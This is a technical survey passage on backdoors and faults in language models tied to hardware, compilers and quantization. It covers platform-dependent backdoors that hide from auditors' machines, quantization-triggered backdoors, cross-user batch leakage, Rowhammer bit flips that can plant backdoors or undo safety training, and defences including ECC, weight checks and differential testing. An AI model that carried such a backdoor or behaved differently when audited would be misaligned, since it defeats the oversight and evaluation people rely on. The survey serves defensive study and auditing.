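Language models can be altered so that their behaviour depends on the platform whatever the request, not only on a few chosen inputs. Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) did this in *FloatDoor* with versions of Qwen3, an openly released model from Alibaba. One version wrote insecure code in 49% of test tasks on the A100, the intended target, but in only 16% on an H200, which stood in for an auditor's machine. The baseline was 12%. The 49% is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of nine points, so the size of the effect is rather uncertain, but the gap between the machines is large. Scores on two general benchmarks changed by less than two points.

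CertiK gave a similar demonstration in November 2026, with a language model that answered a greeting politely when run on an A100 but opened a program when run on a Mac.

Loose and colleagues tested defences on a more harmless model, which began its answers with a different invisible character on each of two GPUs. Either running the model in float32 or pruning the smallest 10% of its weights cut the share of prompts on which both GPUs produced their assigned character from 100% to below 1%. Both changes moved benchmark scores by less than a point, although float32 made the model much slower. Adding random noise to the weights worked less well. A moderate amount left the rate at 65%, and the amount needed to reduce it to chance also ruined the model. The group did not test attackers who prepare for these defences.

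This measure has the same flaw as the one for image models, because the rate would also fall to zero if both GPUs started producing the same character. The result therefore shows that the two GPUs no longer differed as planned, but it does not show whether the planted behaviour vanished from both or spread to both.

Research on compilers suggests that the second possibility is real. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) showed that official, unmodified compilers can activate a backdoor that is dormant before compilation. They also found inputs that trigger changed predictions in 31 of 100 popular models, apparently without anyone having intended it. In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied seven language models with one to eight billion weights. Their backdoor activates only when the input contains a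 trigger and the model has been optimized for deployment.

With the trigger, the attacker's answer appeared about 85% of the time after compilation with PyTorch's standard compiler. The rate was 62% with an optimization that mainly changes how the work is scheduled and 95% with 8-bit quantization, so the attack was stronger when the arithmetic changed more. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact software. When Wang and colleagues moved models prepared for the PyTorch compiler to vLLM, a widely used serving program, the rate was still 55%. The 8-bit backdoor needs a trigger as well as quantization, so even a test of the deployed configuration could easily miss it.

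The group tried three defences against the compiled version. Adding noise to the input lowered the average success rate from 85% to 47%, but the rate fell from 92% to 25% on one model and only from 79% to 78% on another. Higher precision left the rate at 77%, which seems to contradict the float32 result of Loose and colleagues. But higher precision also changed the uncompiled model's behaviour, reducing the share of triggered inputs that got a harmless answer from 89% to 23%.

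At higher precision, the share of harmless answers before compilation and the share of malicious answers after it added up to about 100% for each of the seven models, as would be expected if the compiled and uncompiled versions now agreed, mostly on the attacker's answer. Removing the numerical difference thus made the backdoor easier to find but did not remove it.

Fine-tuning the later layers on a small set of trusted data was the only defence that worked consistently. It cut the attacks' success rate to 0.6% on average and 2% at most, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. This fits the result for image models. However, none of these attackers had prepared for fine-tuning, whereas Dong and colleagues did in their attack on quantized models.

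### Leakage between users' requests

A model's response to one request can also depend on other users' requests in the same batch. Many systems quantize the activations (the values the network computes as it runs) as well as the weights. With dynamic quantization, the software recalculates the step size for the activations each time. If it uses one step size for the whole batch, the largest value in any request affects how the others are rounded.

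For 8 bits, the step is the range of the values divided by 255. If one user's values run from −1 to 1, the step is about 0.0078, and a value of 0.30 rounds to 0.298. If another user's request in the same batch contains a value of 9, the range grows to 10, the step grows to 0.039, and the same 0.30 rounds to 0.314. The first user's output changes slightly, and the change carries information about the second user's request.

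*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, found this unintended leak in 269 public model files on Hugging Face, out of 1,680 examined. The files were in ONNX, a common format for moving models between programs. The study proved 361 files free of leakage and reached no definite result for the other 1,050. The leaking files are 16% of the total but 43% of those with a definite result. Every leak came from a standard operation that computes the smallest and largest values across the entire batch.

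The group thought the leak might be difficult to exploit. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) later exploited it in *Quantamination* under favourable conditions, recovering 99.6% to 100% of the words and word fragments in another user's text. Their language models were tiny, with at most 135 million weights, each batch held only two requests, and the accuracy figures exclude attempts that took more than four hours. Commercial services are also noisier. One returned varying probabilities when the group sent it the same prompt 20 times with randomness nominally switched off. Nobody has yet shown that the attack works against a commercial service.

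Computing a separate step size for each token (a word or word fragment) prevents this leak, because one user's values no longer affect how another's are rounded. The change is simple and usually has no drawback. Most serving programs for language models already do this for 8-bit integers, because it is more accurate and can also be faster. According to Foerster and colleagues, a shared step size remains the default in vLLM's on-the-fly 8-bit floating-point mode and in the dynamic quantization tools of ONNX Runtime and PyTorch, and it is an option in SGLang, another serving program. With a shared step size, testing one request at a time doesn't reproduce how the model behaves in a mixed batch.

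Küchler and colleagues' Batch Isolation Checker can prove that requests don't interfere with each other by analysing the model's operations before deployment. They built it to catch models deliberately altered to mix users' data. It gives each user's input a numbered label and follows the labels through every operation. When an operation combines two values, the result gets the labels of both. The model passes only if each output carries no label but its own user's.

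Tracking every combination of labels for millions of values would take too much memory, so the checker keeps only the lowest and highest label for each value. The value depends on one user if the two labels are equal, and on at least two if they differ. Combining values can only lower the minimum or raise the maximum, so labels that differ will still differ after later operations.

Checking even the most complex models took under 30 minutes on an ordinary 32-processor server. The proof covers only the model's operations. It assumes that the server assembles batches correctly and that the compiler translates the model faithfully, and it does not cover indirect clues such as response times. It holds only for the input sizes that the checker analysed, so an operator has to run the checker for every size in use.

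## Bit flips in stored weights, and how to protect against them

The attacks described so far can, at least in principle, be detected before a model goes into service, by finding prepared weights, a tampered quantization tool or two chips that produce different results. A bit flip changes sound weights only after testing, in the memory of the machine that runs the model. Protection therefore has to work while the model is running. A signature on the model file doesn't help, because the file on disk stays intact.

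Flips also happen by accident, through cosmic radiation or failing hardware, and large models tolerate most of them. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) flipped about 15.5 million randomly drawn bits in the 8-bit weights of Llama-2-7B in each of 1,000 trials. Perplexity, normally about 5, rose above 100 in only one trial, compared with 34 for Qwen2.5-7B. But they also found single flips that ruined each model. One raised Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity from about 6 to 428,000. Random faults rarely hit such a bit, but an attacker who knows the weights can look for one.

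### Rowhammer and the hardware it affects

Rowhammer is a method of flipping bits in memory that the attacker's program has no permission to change. Memory chips store bits as tiny electric charges in tightly packed rows, and repeatedly reading one row can disturb the charges in the rows next to it. Researchers first demonstrated this in 2014 on ordinary computer memory.

The attacker has to run a program on the machine that holds the model, but the program needs no special privileges. According to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), the attacker could be another customer on a shared GPU, or untrusted code could be running on a GPU with a single user. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* adds that such code could come from a downloaded model, a software package or a sandboxed AI agent.

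To do more than random damage, the attacker also needs to know the weights, which anyone can download if the model is openly released. Keeping the weights secret helps, but they can still leak. CyberInsider's *New GPUBreach attack achieves root access via memory corruption* reports that GPUBreach, a 2026 attack on NVIDIA GPUs, could also leak a language model's weights.

DDR4 memory is vulnerable to bit flips in practice. The first successful attack on DDR5 worked on only one of ten modules, which made DDR5 look much safer, but a later attack produced flips reliably, as Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan recount in *TFL* (2026).

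*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) later reported the first bit flips in GPU memory, eight of them on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation card. In 2026 two other teams, working independently, used flips on two NVIDIA cards to take control of the whole host computer, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*. *GPUThor*, published that August by the Toronto group behind GPUHammer, flipped bits on four workstation cards (the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000). With error correction off, it produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer.

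The Toronto group saw no flips on HBM, the stacked memory in data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100, or on GDDR7, the memory in the newest consumer cards. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because GPU memory is soldered, which makes testing many samples expensive, and Lin and colleagues think that error correction built into the H100 and RTX 5090 probably hides single flips. The A100's safety is especially uncertain. The Next Web relays a report that the GPUThor paper describes a takeover as possible there too, because the A100 uses the same class of error correction as the workstation cards.

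### What one flip does to a weight

The damage from a bit flip depends on the number format and on which bit flips. A bfloat16 weight of 0.5 has an exponent field of 126, which represents 2^(126−127), or 2⁻¹. Flipping the top bit of that field adds 128, which raises the field to 254 and the weight to 2¹²⁷, about 1.7×10³⁸. Flipping any other bit changes the weight far less. For example, flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, and flipping the lowest fraction bit gives about 0.504.

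In a signed 8-bit integer, the top bit counts for −128, so flipping it turns a stored 50 into −78. With a quantization step of 0.01, the weight moves from 0.50 to −0.78, which is the largest change that flipping one of its bits can cause.

Integers thus limit the damage but make it harder to detect. A weight of 10³⁸ usually leads to infinite or invalid results, which crash the program or turn the output into nonsense, while a weight of −0.78 looks like any other.

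An 8-bit model also contains floating-point numbers. The bitsandbytes library leaves one-dimensional sets of weights, such as those that rescale values between layers, in 16-bit floating point. The step sizes are usually floating-point numbers too, and a bit flip in one rescales every weight in its group.

### Broken models, targeted changes and planted backdoors

Most of the research aims simply to break a model. In 2019 Rakin and colleagues cut the accuracy of a ResNet-18 image classifier from 69.8% to 0.1% with 13 flips, as Karamat, Saif and Chamon recount in *BitFlipScope* (2025). Rakin's group simulated the flips in software. *BitFlipScope* also describes a later study that used Rowhammer on 11 types of quantized network and needed between 2 and 24 flips. Two flips reduced MobileNetV2's accuracy by more than 75%.

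GPUHammer flipped bits in model weights stored on a real GPU. Flipping one bit in each of five image classifiers reduced their accuracy to below 1%, in one case from 80% to 0.1%.

Language models are no sturdier, although their many weights and redundancy gave researchers some reason to expect that they would be. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, simulated flips in seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. In bfloat16, flipping one bit in each model cut its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to zero. Guessing would score 25%, so the models had probably stopped giving answers in the expected form.

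The integer versions were a little more robust. When the group could change only the 8-bit weights, one flip was enough to break the model in 11 of 14 combinations of model and test. They also counted the bits that could each break a model alone. On MMLU, they found between 8 and 53 in each bfloat16 model, but only two in each of six integer models and none in the seventh. When they could also change the parts that stay in 16 bits, one flip was enough every time.

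Bit flips that break a model are easy to notice. In 2026, Guo and colleagues instead made models give a chosen wrong answer to chosen questions, using fewer than 50 flips and causing little other damage. In their example, the model names William Henry Harrison as the first president of the United States but still answers unrelated questions correctly. PrisonBreak, an earlier attack they describe, needed fewer than 25 flips to make a model produce harmful content that its safety training would have blocked. Another attack, Flip-Agent, altered AI agents' tool calls as well as their answers.

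Targeted bit flips can also raise the cost of using a model. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a small routing layer sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. In *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed that flips in the routing weights can make answers run on until they hit the length limit, so customers who pay per token pay more. The average increase they report, 5,912%, comes from switching off experts by hand and is an upper bound on what the flips can do. Users might well mistake the long answers for a quirk of the model.

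The third possible outcome is a backdoor. According to Liu and Chen, a study called ONEFLIP showed that a single flip can plant one. A backdoor is the hardest case for a tester, because even an evaluation run after the flip will probably miss behaviour that needs a trigger. A check on the weights themselves doesn't depend on the trigger.

The clearest results on real hardware come from attacks that broke image classifiers. For language models, most researchers changed the bits in software and assumed that Rowhammer could do the same. However, Karamat and colleagues list one physical attack on a language model, which cut the accuracy of GPT-2, a small and old model, from 78% to below 5%.

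The assumption gives the attacker more control than Rowhammer does, because Rowhammer flips only weak memory cells. Even on the most vulnerable GPUThor card, fewer than one bit in 20,000 flipped. To break a model, an attacker needs only one damaging bit to be stored in a weak cell, and has several such bits to choose from, but forcing a precise wrong answer may require dozens of bits to line up with weak cells.

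### Error-correcting memory and the makers' advice

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores a few extra bits with each small chunk of data. In the most common kind, these are chosen so that any two valid patterns differ in at least four bits. If one bit flips, the stored pattern differs from the original in one bit and from every other valid pattern in at least three, so the memory controller can safely restore the original. Two flips can leave the pattern halfway between two valid ones. The controller can then detect the error but can't recover the data, so it reports an uncorrectable error. After three flips, the stored pattern may be only one bit away from the wrong valid pattern. The controller then "corrects" the data to the wrong value without signalling that it is wrong.

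ECC would have corrected every flip that Lin and colleagues saw in 2025, because all of them were single-bit flips, so NVIDIA told its customers in July 2025 to switch it on. On the A6000, ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory and slows models down by up to 10%. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, newer Hopper and Blackwell cards with error correction inside the memory chips use it automatically.

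GPUThor showed that this advice isn't enough. The researchers attacked one section of memory on their own A6000 for a day with ECC on. They recorded 11 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption, according to The Hacker News. Each uncorrectable error stopped every program on the card until someone reset the card.

The single silent corruption is the more worrying result for a model. But the attacker has little control over where three weak cells lie close together, and meanwhile the card crashes about every two hours. ECC therefore still makes changing a chosen weight much harder, though no longer impossible.

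Taking over the machine may be an easier way around ECC. GPUThor also gave an ordinary program full control of the host computer while ECC was on. An attacker with that control can overwrite the weights directly, without further bit flips, and disable any checking program on the same machine.

NVIDIA updated its guidance in August 2026. OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, passed it on to the operators of its machines. NVIDIA still recommends ECC but says operators shouldn't treat it as a complete solution. It also advises them to turn on the IOMMU, a unit that limits which parts of the host's memory a GPU can reach, and to review who shares each GPU. For systems that need higher assurance, NVIDIA recommends its data-centre products.

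The IOMMU protects the host more than the model, since the weights are in the GPU's own memory. It doesn't fully protect the host either. The two independent takeovers of 2026 worked only with the IOMMU off, which is a common default, but GPUBreach used flaws in NVIDIA's driver to get full control with it on.

Monitoring is probably the most useful of these defences. ECC counts the errors it corrects and those it can't, and an attack produces many of both before it achieves anything precise. The GPUThor paper recommends treating a sudden rise in corrected errors as an attack in progress. It also recommends against sharing a GPU between customers who don't trust each other, which would be expensive for companies that sell GPU time by the hour.

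A driver update can't fully fix a weakness in the memory chips. The researchers say a complete fix needs stronger error correction or new protections inside future GPU memory. They planned to publish their attack code on 15 November 2026, so operators should assume others can now repeat the attack.

For main memory, AMD similarly recommends using ECC and refreshing the memory more often than the standard rate, as quoted by TechPowerUp. Refreshing restores the charge in each row, so doing it more often leaves an attacker less time to disturb that charge. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) adds that ordinary ECC also misses a substantial share of the accidental errors in modern servers, and suggests Chipkill, a stronger kind of ECC, instead.

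### Checks on the weights while the model runs

Software can check the weights independently of the memory hardware. The usual tool is a checksum, a short number computed from a group of weights and stored when the model is known to be sound. If recomputing the checksum later gives a different number, at least one weight in the group has changed.

RADAR, a scheme that Liu and Chen tested on language models, keeps a two-bit checksum for every 512 weights. The checksums add 0.05% to storage, and checking them slows the reading of a prompt by 2% to 5%. It slows text generation much more, by 32% to 131% on the three larger models. To generate each token, the GPU has to go through all the weights but does relatively little arithmetic, so the checking becomes a large part of the work.

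A bigger problem is that RADAR responds to an error by suppressing the whole group of weights rather than restoring it. In the trials with millions of random flips, this destroyed all four models every time, although the same models without protection survived at least 96% of the trials. A mismatch should trigger a reload from an uncorrupted copy.

Short checksums also have collisions, where different weights give the same number. In each of Liu and Chen's three test cases, an attacker who knew the scheme could have got past RADAR with two coordinated flips instead of one. A long cryptographic digest would prevent this, but it takes more computation, so an operator would probably run it at intervals rather than for every token.

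Karamat and colleagues protect vision transformers by replacing the lowest bit of every weight with a parity bit, a one-bit checksum that makes the weight's number of ones even. This needs no extra storage but slightly reduces precision. The check detects errors only when an odd number of bits in a weight have flipped. When a weight fails the check, the software sets it to zero, which does much less harm than zeroing 512 weights. Accuracy stayed above 85% with up to about one flip in every 50,000 bits.

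Range checks are simpler still. The operator records the smallest and largest weight in each layer, then scans the weights and raises an alarm if any falls outside that range. This would immediately catch the bfloat16 weight that jumped to 1.7×10³⁸, as well as many accidental faults.

A range check would miss the integer example. With a step of 0.01 and 8 bits, the largest weight in the group is probably about 1.27, so −0.78 is well within the normal range. The check can also miss flips in floating-point models. Guo and colleagues restricted their single-flip attack to changes that keep the weight within its layer's range, and it still broke all seven models. A range check is worth having because it takes little compute, but passing it is only weak evidence that the weights are intact.

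In NeuroPots, the defender adds decoy neurons before deployment that look like attractive targets to an attacker searching for the most damaging bits, and then monitors only those neurons. If their weights change, the software restores them from a clean copy in secure storage. Karamat and colleagues report that this can bring accuracy back to 90%. Monitoring a few neurons should take much less work than monitoring billions of weights, but the scheme relies on the attacker targeting the decoys. Random faults will nearly always hit other weights, and so will the flips of an attacker who can recognise the decoys or who wants a targeted change rather than the greatest damage.

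LM-Fix, a system by Tahmasivand and colleagues, tests the computation instead of the stored bits. It runs a fixed test input of about 200 tokens through the model and compares the final layer's values with a stored reference. Even a small change in an early layer usually alters those values. The comparison caught more than 94% of random single flips and nearly all multiple flips, and slowed the models by about 1% to 7.7%.

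Testing a model by running it can find faults that a checksum over the weights would miss. GPUBreach lowered a model's accuracy by altering the code of NVIDIA's mathematics library, without changing the weights. A checksum would have missed this, but a test that runs the model might have caught it. LM-Fix also detects faults in the processor's cache and in the arithmetic.

The comparison has to be exact, so a different chip, compiler or batch size could raise a false alarm. The operator therefore has to record the reference on the deployed configuration, and again whenever that configuration changes.

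Karamat and colleagues criticise relying on one fixed input. Some parts of the network may hardly respond to it, and an attacker who knows the input can look for flips that it doesn't reveal. The 94% figure also comes from random flips, and the remaining 6% may include bits that an attacker would want to flip. Changing the test input from time to time and keeping it secret would make it harder for an attacker to find flips that the test misses.

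How often to check the model depends on how fast an attacker can produce a useful bit flip. LM-Fix normally tests the model after every prompt, before the user sees the answer. Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that longer intervals are also safe, because GPUHammer needed about 30 hours per section of memory to produce a useful flip. That argument is now weaker because, according to The Next Web, GPUThor does in 1.1 minutes what took 21.9 hours with the GPUHammer patterns.

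Once a check fails, the simplest repair is to reload the model from a verified file. LM-Fix stores redundant data equal to 1.9% to 5% of the model's size, from which it can recalculate up to 50 damaged weights per layer, more than 100 times faster than a full reload. Karamat and colleagues suggest BitFlipScope for machines on which a reload is impractical. If a clean copy exists, their software compares the internal values of the two models to find the damaged layer and restores only that part. Without a clean copy, it slightly strengthens and weakens each block of the network and looks for one that affects the output unusually strongly. It can then reduce that block's influence, though it can't recover the original weights. For a server with a sound copy on disk, a reload is safer than either method, and the operator should find out what caused the flip before putting the machine back into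 service.

### Making each flip matter less

Liu and Chen's own defence, published in March 2026, is based on outliers instead of looking for flips. These outliers, which Dettmers and colleagues found in language models, are the few channels whose values are far larger than the rest. An error in a weight has an effect proportional to the value the weight multiplies, so a flip does the most damage when that value is an outlier. In all three models that Liu and Chen examined closely, the single flip that ruined the model affected one of the two most extreme channels in its layer.

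Their remedy is to spread the outliers out. A layer multiplies its inputs X by its weights W. If Q is a rotation, meaning a matrix for which QQᵀ = I, then

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

The layer can therefore use rotated inputs and rotated weights and still give the same result, apart from rounding. Suppose one channel carries the value 10 and a flip changes its weight by 1.28, as in the integer example. The output is then wrong by 12.8. A full rotation over 4,096 channels divides the 10 by 64, the square root of 4,096, and turns it into 4,096 values of about 0.16. The same flip now shifts the output by only 0.2. In practice the other channels also contribute to each rotated value, so the error doesn't always shrink this much.

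The software rotates and quantizes the weights once, before deployment, and rotates the inputs as the model runs. To save time, it mixes the channels with the largest values most thoroughly.

Liu and Chen compared this method with RADAR and two other methods on an H200 GPU. Forget and Rewire (FaR) shares the work of important weights with parts of the network that contribute little. QuaRot also uses rotations, but it was designed to make low-bit quantization more accurate, not to stop attacks. The last column gives the number of bit flips, chosen for maximum damage, needed to push perplexity above 100 in eight models.

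| Protection | Extra storage | Slower at reading a prompt | Slower at generating a token | Flips to break the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 2 to 18 |
| FaR | 1.4% | 149% to 759% | 51% to 221% | 46 at most |
| RADAR | 0.05% | 2% to 5% | −1% to 131% | 100 at most |
| QuaRot | 0.02% to 0.10% | 14% to 68% | 4% to 15% | 40 to more than 100 |
| Rotated Robustness | 0.10% to 0.58% | 5% to 14% | 0.5% to 10% | 79 to more than 100 |

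The overheads for FaR and RADAR come from Liu and Chen's own GPU implementations. Both methods were designed for smaller networks and other hardware, so a better implementation might be faster.

The new method clearly beats QuaRot only on the three smallest models, which have at most half a billion weights. With either method, none of the five larger models failed within 100 flips. An operator who already uses rotation-based quantization for accuracy may therefore have most of this protection.

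Liu and Chen also considered an attacker who knows the exact rotation and wants to reproduce the error that one flip caused in the original model. This took between 1,906 and 12,197 flips, depending on the model, far more than any Rowhammer attack on a model has targeted. They note that these counts aren't lower bounds, because a different error might do similar damage with fewer flips.

The protection covers only the large weight matrices. It leaves out the weights that rescale values between layers, the table that turns words into numbers, and the step sizes of the quantization, all of which an attacker could target instead. The experiments measured general damage, through perplexity and benchmark scores, so they don't show whether rotation stops a targeted change or a backdoor, neither of which needs to cause much general damage. The software also quantizes the weights again after rotating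 them, so any earlier safety tests need repeating.

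## Testing the quantized model against the original

The most direct way to find a backdoor that depends on quantization is to run the quantized model and the original on the same inputs and compare their outputs. This differential test takes little more work than running an ordinary evaluation twice, and it would probably have exposed most of the attacked language models described above. Quantization also changes some answers in models without a backdoor, so the tester has to know how much change is normal.

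An audit of this kind has six steps:

1. Record the deployed configuration.
2. Obtain the exact quantized model that will run, or produce it with the same tool and settings.
3. Run the same safety, security and utility tests on the original and on the quantized model.
4. Compare the answers prompt by prompt.
5. Compare the changes with those in a trusted model after the same quantization.
6. Decide, using limits chosen before the tests began.

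### Recording the configuration and obtaining the model

A quantized format's name can misstate how many bits per weight a model file stores. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) measured the files of two models with 27 and 31 billion weights and found that the "3-bit" versions stored 4.31 and 4.01 bits per weight, because such files keep some parts of the network at higher precision. Ferrara then asked the models to continue articles that opened with a stereotype. The share of answers that challenged, corrected or declined the stereotype stayed within 5 points of full precision down to 4.0 measured bits, but fell by 25 to 54 points in the four versions at 2.8 bits and below. Sorting the files by label would have put the "3-bit" versions much too close to the ones that failed.

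The record also has to include the format of the key-value (KV) cache, where the server keeps intermediate values for the earlier part of the conversation while a language model writes. The server can quantize this cache without quantizing the weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports refusal rates on 520 harmful requests for several cache formats. DeepSeek-7B refused 93.8% of them with a 16-bit cache, 91.9% with a 4-bit cache and only 47.7% with a 3-bit cache. Gemma-2-9B still refused 98.3% with a 3-bit cache, so results for one model don't carry over to another.

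Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, found that a model's answers under LLM.int8() depend on which other questions are in the same batch. In each of six small models, rearranging the batches changed 57% to 119% as many answers as quantization did. NF4 did not have this problem. Testers using LLM.int8() should therefore run the quantized model several times with different batches to see how many answers change because of batching alone.

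Anyone who receives a GPTQ, AWQ or GGUF file should test that file rather than a fresh conversion of the original, because a fresh conversion would lack anything a tampered quantization tool had added. An organisation that quantizes the model itself should use the same copy of the tool for testing and deployment, and the same calibration data if the method needs any.

### Running the same tests on both versions

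Utility tests can't replace safety tests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared text quality and refusals across 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to about seven billion weights. In nine combinations, quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points, even though no attacker was involved. Seven of the nine were among the 11 AWQ or GPTQ versions tested.

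The largest of these falls may not come from rounding alone. Llama 3.2 1B's refusal rate fell by 62 points under AWQ and 68 under GPTQ, but its quality score rose by more than 8 points, which rounding errors don't normally cause. Something else may have changed too, such as the software or the prompt formatting. An audit should keep everything except the quantization the same in both runs, or the tester won't know what caused a difference.

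Perplexity is also a poor substitute for comparing the two models' answers. Rath and Maliakkal (2026) report in *Quantization Undoes Alignment* that 4-bit quantization raised perplexity by less than 3% in three models, but the quantized models gave stereotyped answers to 2.5% to 5.6% of the test items that the originals had answered without bias. At 3 bits, the share was 6% to 21%.

Short safety tests can miss changes in longer text. Two of the heavily compressed models in Ferrara's study still wrote proper articles but rebutted the stereotype about 28 points less often. Their scores on the refusal and multiple-choice tests that flagged them changed by only 3 to 8 points, and none of those tests measured the rebuttals. The tests should therefore include the kind of text the deployed model will write. Testers also need to distinguish bad behaviour from breakdown, since another version in the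 same study just repeated the article's opening in 53% of its answers.

Kadadekar offers a quick way to decide which files to test first when there are many. The method scores how far the wording of a model's refusals has drifted from the original model's. Among 45 versions, it flagged all ten of the most worrying (the nine above and one borderline case) for full safety testing and put 23 in a low-risk group. But Kadadekar calibrated the score on those same 45 versions, and an attacker could evade it by leaving the wording of refusals unchanged.

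The scoring method can also create differences. On one set of 2,000 questions, Abbas and colleagues found that 4-bit quantization raised a small model's accuracy by 9.8 points under one common method of scoring multiple-choice answers and lowered it by 13.6 points under another. Their refusal detector, a list of phrases, found only a third of the refusals that human readers had marked. One family of models wrote its refusals with a curly apostrophe that the list lacked, and other refusals began too late in the answer to be detected. (The sample deliberately included 20 such cases, and the detector found 60% of the rest.) A corrected version found 80%.

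An error that affects both versions equally can shrink a difference but can't create one. But if quantization changes how the model words its refusals, a detector may miss more of them in one version than in the other. Suppose both versions refuse 95% of harmful requests, but the detector recognises 90% of the original's refusals and only 80% of the quantized model's. The measured refusal rates are then 85.5% and 76%, a fall of 9.5 points even though the true rate is the same. In the real data, the corrected detector recorded a 4.7-point fall in refusals at 4 bits, while the rise in harmful answers was only about 2.6 points after Abbas and colleagues calibrated that figure against human labels.

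The simplest safeguard is for a person to read the answers whose labels changed, which can also reveal that the automatic score was too low. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) found a 6.2-point rise in harmful answers for one model with an automatic judge and a 19.4-point rise with hand labels, although the second figure has a wide margin of error (6 to 33 points).

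### Comparing answers prompt by prompt

A test can only reveal behaviour that appears in it. Suppose the quantized model misbehaves on 1% of prompts. A random prompt misses the behaviour 99% of the time, and 300 independent prompts all miss it with probability

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If a behaviour appears in 1% of answers, a test with 300 prompts has about a 5% chance of missing it. The number of prompts needed for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once is roughly 3 divided by its frequency, so a behaviour that appears once in a thousand answers needs about 3,000 prompts. If a model inserts an advertisement in 20% of its answers, a test with only 20 prompts has about a 1% chance of missing it.

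A single misbehaviour by the quantized model doesn't show that quantization caused it, because the original model makes mistakes too. The tester therefore runs both versions on the same prompts and counts only those on which one version misbehaves and the other doesn't. If quantization has no overall tendency to increase or reduce misbehaviour, each of these prompts is equally likely to have changed in either direction. Under this assumption, the exact McNemar test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

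Suppose ten answers change, six towards harmful compliance and four away from it. There are 1,024 equally likely ways for ten coins to fall, and 386 of them have at least six heads. Counting splits that are as uneven in the other direction doubles this:

p = 2 × 386 / 1,024 ≈ 0.75

Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven three times in four, so it is unremarkable. With 60 changes towards harmful compliance and four away from it, the p-value is below one in ten trillion. In a test of 300 prompts, harmful compliance would have risen by 0.7 percentage points in the first case and 18.7 in the second.

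Mistral-7B with a 4-bit KV cache shows why it matters to compare individual answers and count the changes in each direction. According to *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, the model answered 15.2% of the requests it had refused before quantization. But its overall refusal rate barely moved, from 63.1% to 61.9%. These figures imply about 50 changes from refusal to compliance and 44 from compliance to refusal (p ≈ 0.6), so quantizing the cache made the model less consistent but not clearly more compliant.

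A tester should still read those 50 answers, because an attacker might target a single topic. If most of them concerned one company's products, for example, the overall balance would not show it. Running the McNemar test separately for each topic helps, but it needs enough prompts per topic. Five changed answers on a topic can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05 even if they all change in the same direction, because p is then 2/32, or about 0.06.

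Testing many topics also produces false alarms. With 20 topics and a threshold of 0.05, about one could be flagged by chance alone. Kaya and Abbas and colleagues both use Holm's correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest to be below 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on. A topic flagged only before the correction is worth testing again with new prompts.

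### How much quantization changes a model without an attacker

Ordinary quantization can weaken a model's safety training. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) tested 66 quantized variants of four language models on four safety benchmarks. The variants were made with four methods that quantize a finished model and two that involve further training. Both kinds of method could make a model less safe, and none was consistently best across models, benchmarks and precisions. A tester therefore has to measure the normal amount of harm for a given format instead of looking it up.

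Kaya measured how much replies normally change in three chat models with three to four billion weights. Running the same 16-bit weights twice gave identical text. The 8-bit versions repeated only 7% to 35% of the replies word for word, and the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts. These verdict changes nearly cancelled out, so the rate of harmful answers moved by at most 1.2 points. A changed answer alone therefore doesn't show that anything is wrong.

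At 4 bits, two of the three models shifted, in opposite directions. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts (requests written to get around safety training) at 16 bits and with 34.8% at 4 bits. It switched from complying to refusing on 54 prompts and the other way on 13, far too uneven a split for chance. Its refusal rate on harmless requests written in the same style also rose by 5.7 percentage points, so the lower compliance is not clearly an improvement. When Kaya supplied the opening words of a harmful reply, Qwen2.5 3B continued it 18.0% of the time at 16 bits and 24.2% at 4 bits. A 4-bit file from llama.cpp (the Q4_K_M type) shifted neither model.

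A very small p-value shows that two versions differ, but not that someone planned the difference. A single trusted model is also a weak basis for comparison. The best comparison is with the unmodified model that the suspect one was made from, quantized with the same tool and settings. In Song and colleagues' experiments, this would have been enough to tell whether the difference was planned, because quantization hardly changed the unmodified model. If the publisher doesn't name the starting model, several trusted models of similar size and design at least give a range of ordinary differences.

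In some cases it will remain unclear whether the change in behaviour was deliberate. If Kadadekar's figures are right, quantization can accidentally lower a model's refusal rate by more than 60 percentage points, which is more than some deliberate attacks achieve.

### Deciding whether to use the model

If a quantized model answers dangerous requests that the original refuses, it is unfit for use, whether the cause is an attack or an accident. But the cause affects what the deployer can do next. If the change was accidental, another format or a higher precision may solve the problem, and Kaya found no significant shift in any 8-bit version. If the deployer suspects an attack, the original weights can't be trusted in any format.

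Quantizing the original model again with a separate, trusted copy of the tool can narrow down the cause. If the behaviour disappears, it probably came from the supplied file or the tool that made it. If it remains, it comes from the original weights, though it may not have been put there deliberately.

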